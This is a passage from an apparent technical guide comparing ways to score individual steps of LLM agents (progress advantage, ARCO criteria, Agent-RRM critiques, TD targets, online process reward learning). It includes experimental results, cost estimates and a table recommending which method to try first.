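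In a controlled experiment, the substitution made it much harder to pick out successful attempts. The paper trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Sokoban, so the true starting model was known, and chose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. Using the true starting model, the method chose a successful attempt every time. Using the base model from before instruction tuning, it beat a random pick by only 4.1 points. Averaging the weights of the base and final models recovered about 60% of the difference. In FrozenLake, where moves sometimes fail by chance, all the choices of starting model did about equally well, but far worse than a perfect pick.

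A more basic limit is that the derivation defines the advantage by the reward used in the model's own training, not by the new environment's success test. The advantage should carry over when the new task calls for habits that training rewarded, such as checking a rule before making a tool call, but there is less reason to expect it to work in a puzzle with unfamiliar rules. The best way of combining token scores also varied between tasks, and the paper chose it separately for each one, which a developer with no labelled attempts can't do.

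### Have a model write criteria or a critique first

Reasoning before scoring helped the Qwen3-14B judge, and two methods from 2026 train a model to reason well before it scores. Both need training data, but they show what the written reasoning adds.

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that writes three criteria for each step, scores the step on each from −1 to 1, and averages the scores. In one example, an agent must find the year of founding of the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor. The agent might guess 1755 and be right, but with criteria written for each step, the model can score whether the agent searched for the correct university and whether the evidence supports the final answer.

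The score needs no step labels during reinforcement learning. Training pushes the scores of an attempt to add up to its final reward, with the loss

L = (Σₜ sₜ − r(τ))²

A penalty keeps the criteria close to the wording the model learned at the start. Without it, the model could write nonsense that happened to produce scores with a lower loss. The agent trains on the step scores at the same time, so the scorer keeps receiving examples of the agent's latest mistakes.

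On 500 HotpotQA questions, a 4-billion-parameter agent answered 42.8% exactly right when the scorer wrote criteria, 39.8% when the scorer wrote none, and 38.6% with the PRM of Xi and colleagues. The difference between writing criteria and not writing them was 15 questions for this agent and 6 for a Llama agent, so the criteria seem to help, but not by much.

Tian and colleagues also tested whether the criteria were specific to the step they were written for. They gave another model the criteria and four actions from the same attempt, and it picked the action from that step 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Many of the criteria were evidently general enough to fit a neighbouring step too.

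ARCO used 2,000 training questions with known answers for each dataset, and initial criteria written by GPT-5.4. Scoring each step requires generating a short piece of text and running a scoring pass. This can take little compute, since a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters gave the agent the same accuracy as one with 4 billion.

*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent-RRM, which writes an analysis and a critique, then gives the whole attempt one score. It is therefore an outcome model, though its critique can point to a particular step. A larger language model labelled all its training examples, a first set of 28,000 and a second of 90,000. The table gives results in percent for an 8-billion-parameter agent on GAIA and on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions that require browsing websites.

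| Agent | GAIA | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.4 | 29.0 |
| No further training, second try after reading the critique | 25.2 | 35.5 |
| Trained on correct answers only | 34.0 | 43.5 |
| Trained with the score as well | 36.9 | 45.3 |
| Trained with the score and the critique | 43.7 | 46.2 |

On GAIA, the critique added more than the score did. The percentages are consistent with a test of 103 questions, so the score accounts for three more correct answers and the critique for another seven. The second row is the most relevant to a new environment because it doesn't require training the agent or a test for success. But it gives the agent a second try, and the table has no row for a second try without the critique.

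In an unfamiliar environment, the practical version of both methods is to prompt a judge to write down its criteria and then score each step against them. This costs as much to run as any reasoning judge and has the same weaknesses, but a developer can read the criteria to see what went wrong when a score looks odd.

### Collect a little data and continue training

If the new environment has a success test, it can supply its own training data. How much a PRM needs isn't well established. The closest evidence comes from Xia and colleagues, who found that about 4,000 states gave more than half the gain of 48,000. Those states came from three environments and were used to train a new PRM, so the result doesn't show how fast an existing one adapts. Still, a few thousand states seems a reasonable first target.

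Their tree search used up to 200 rollouts per task and yielded about four training states per task, so collecting 4,000 states takes about 1,000 tasks. Suppose an attempt lasts 20 steps, a rollout from the middle lasts 10, and each action takes one second. The next table compares the tree search with running 16 complete attempts per task, as in the TD method of Xi and colleagues.

| | Tree search | Complete attempts, TD targets |
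|---|---|---|
| Actions per task | 200 × 10 = 2,000 | 16 × 20 = 320 |
| Actions for 1,000 tasks | 2,000,000 | 320,000 |
| Time with 64 copies of the environment | 8.7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Labelled states | about 4,000 | 320,000, many of them near-copies |
| Needs a reset function | yes | no |

The tree-search figure is an upper limit, because the program reuses some of its rollouts. Even so, it seems better to start with complete attempts.

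Training is the smaller part of the work. Shen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 35,000 pairs of attempts in 4 to 10 hours on two GPUs. At that rate, training on a few thousand states would take less than an hour. It's also worth training a second model from the original language model, because data from other environments can make a PRM worse, as it did for Shen and colleagues in WebShop.

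A developer who plans to train the agent anyway can train the scorer alongside it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, sort each batch of attempts into better and worse, then train a second copy of the language model to prefer the better ones. A step's reward is the log-probability ratio between this copy and the agent's previous version. Much like DM-PRM, the method adds the standardised step rewards to the usual advantage, but it needs no outside model or extra attempts.

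The method doesn't strictly need a success test. In SOTOPIA, where agents role-play social situations, another model's ratings determined which conversations were better, and the agent's goal completion rose by up to 48% when it talked with GPT-4o. But the method needs both better and worse attempts at a task. If the agent fails every time, there is nothing to compare, and a yes-or-no question about each step is more useful.

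### Which method to try first

Expert demonstrations are probably more useful for testing a scorer than for training one. Twenty demonstrations, mixed with failed or random attempts, are enough to check roughly whether a scorer beats a step counter before anyone relies on it.

| What is available | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Only the task and the record so far | A judge that reasons before scoring |
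| The same, a goal that describes a final state, and compute for several prompts per step | StateFactory with a strong reasoning model, compared with a judge |
| An open model from before and after reinforcement learning | Progress advantage |
| A success test and an agent to train, but little compute for extra attempts | One yes-or-no question per step, as in DM-PRM |
| A success test and compute for thousands of attempts, but no reset function | Complete attempts with TD targets |
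| A success test, a reset function and more compute | Averaged rollouts or tree search, if complete attempts give labels that are too noisy |
| Demonstrations | A check of any scorer above against a step counter |
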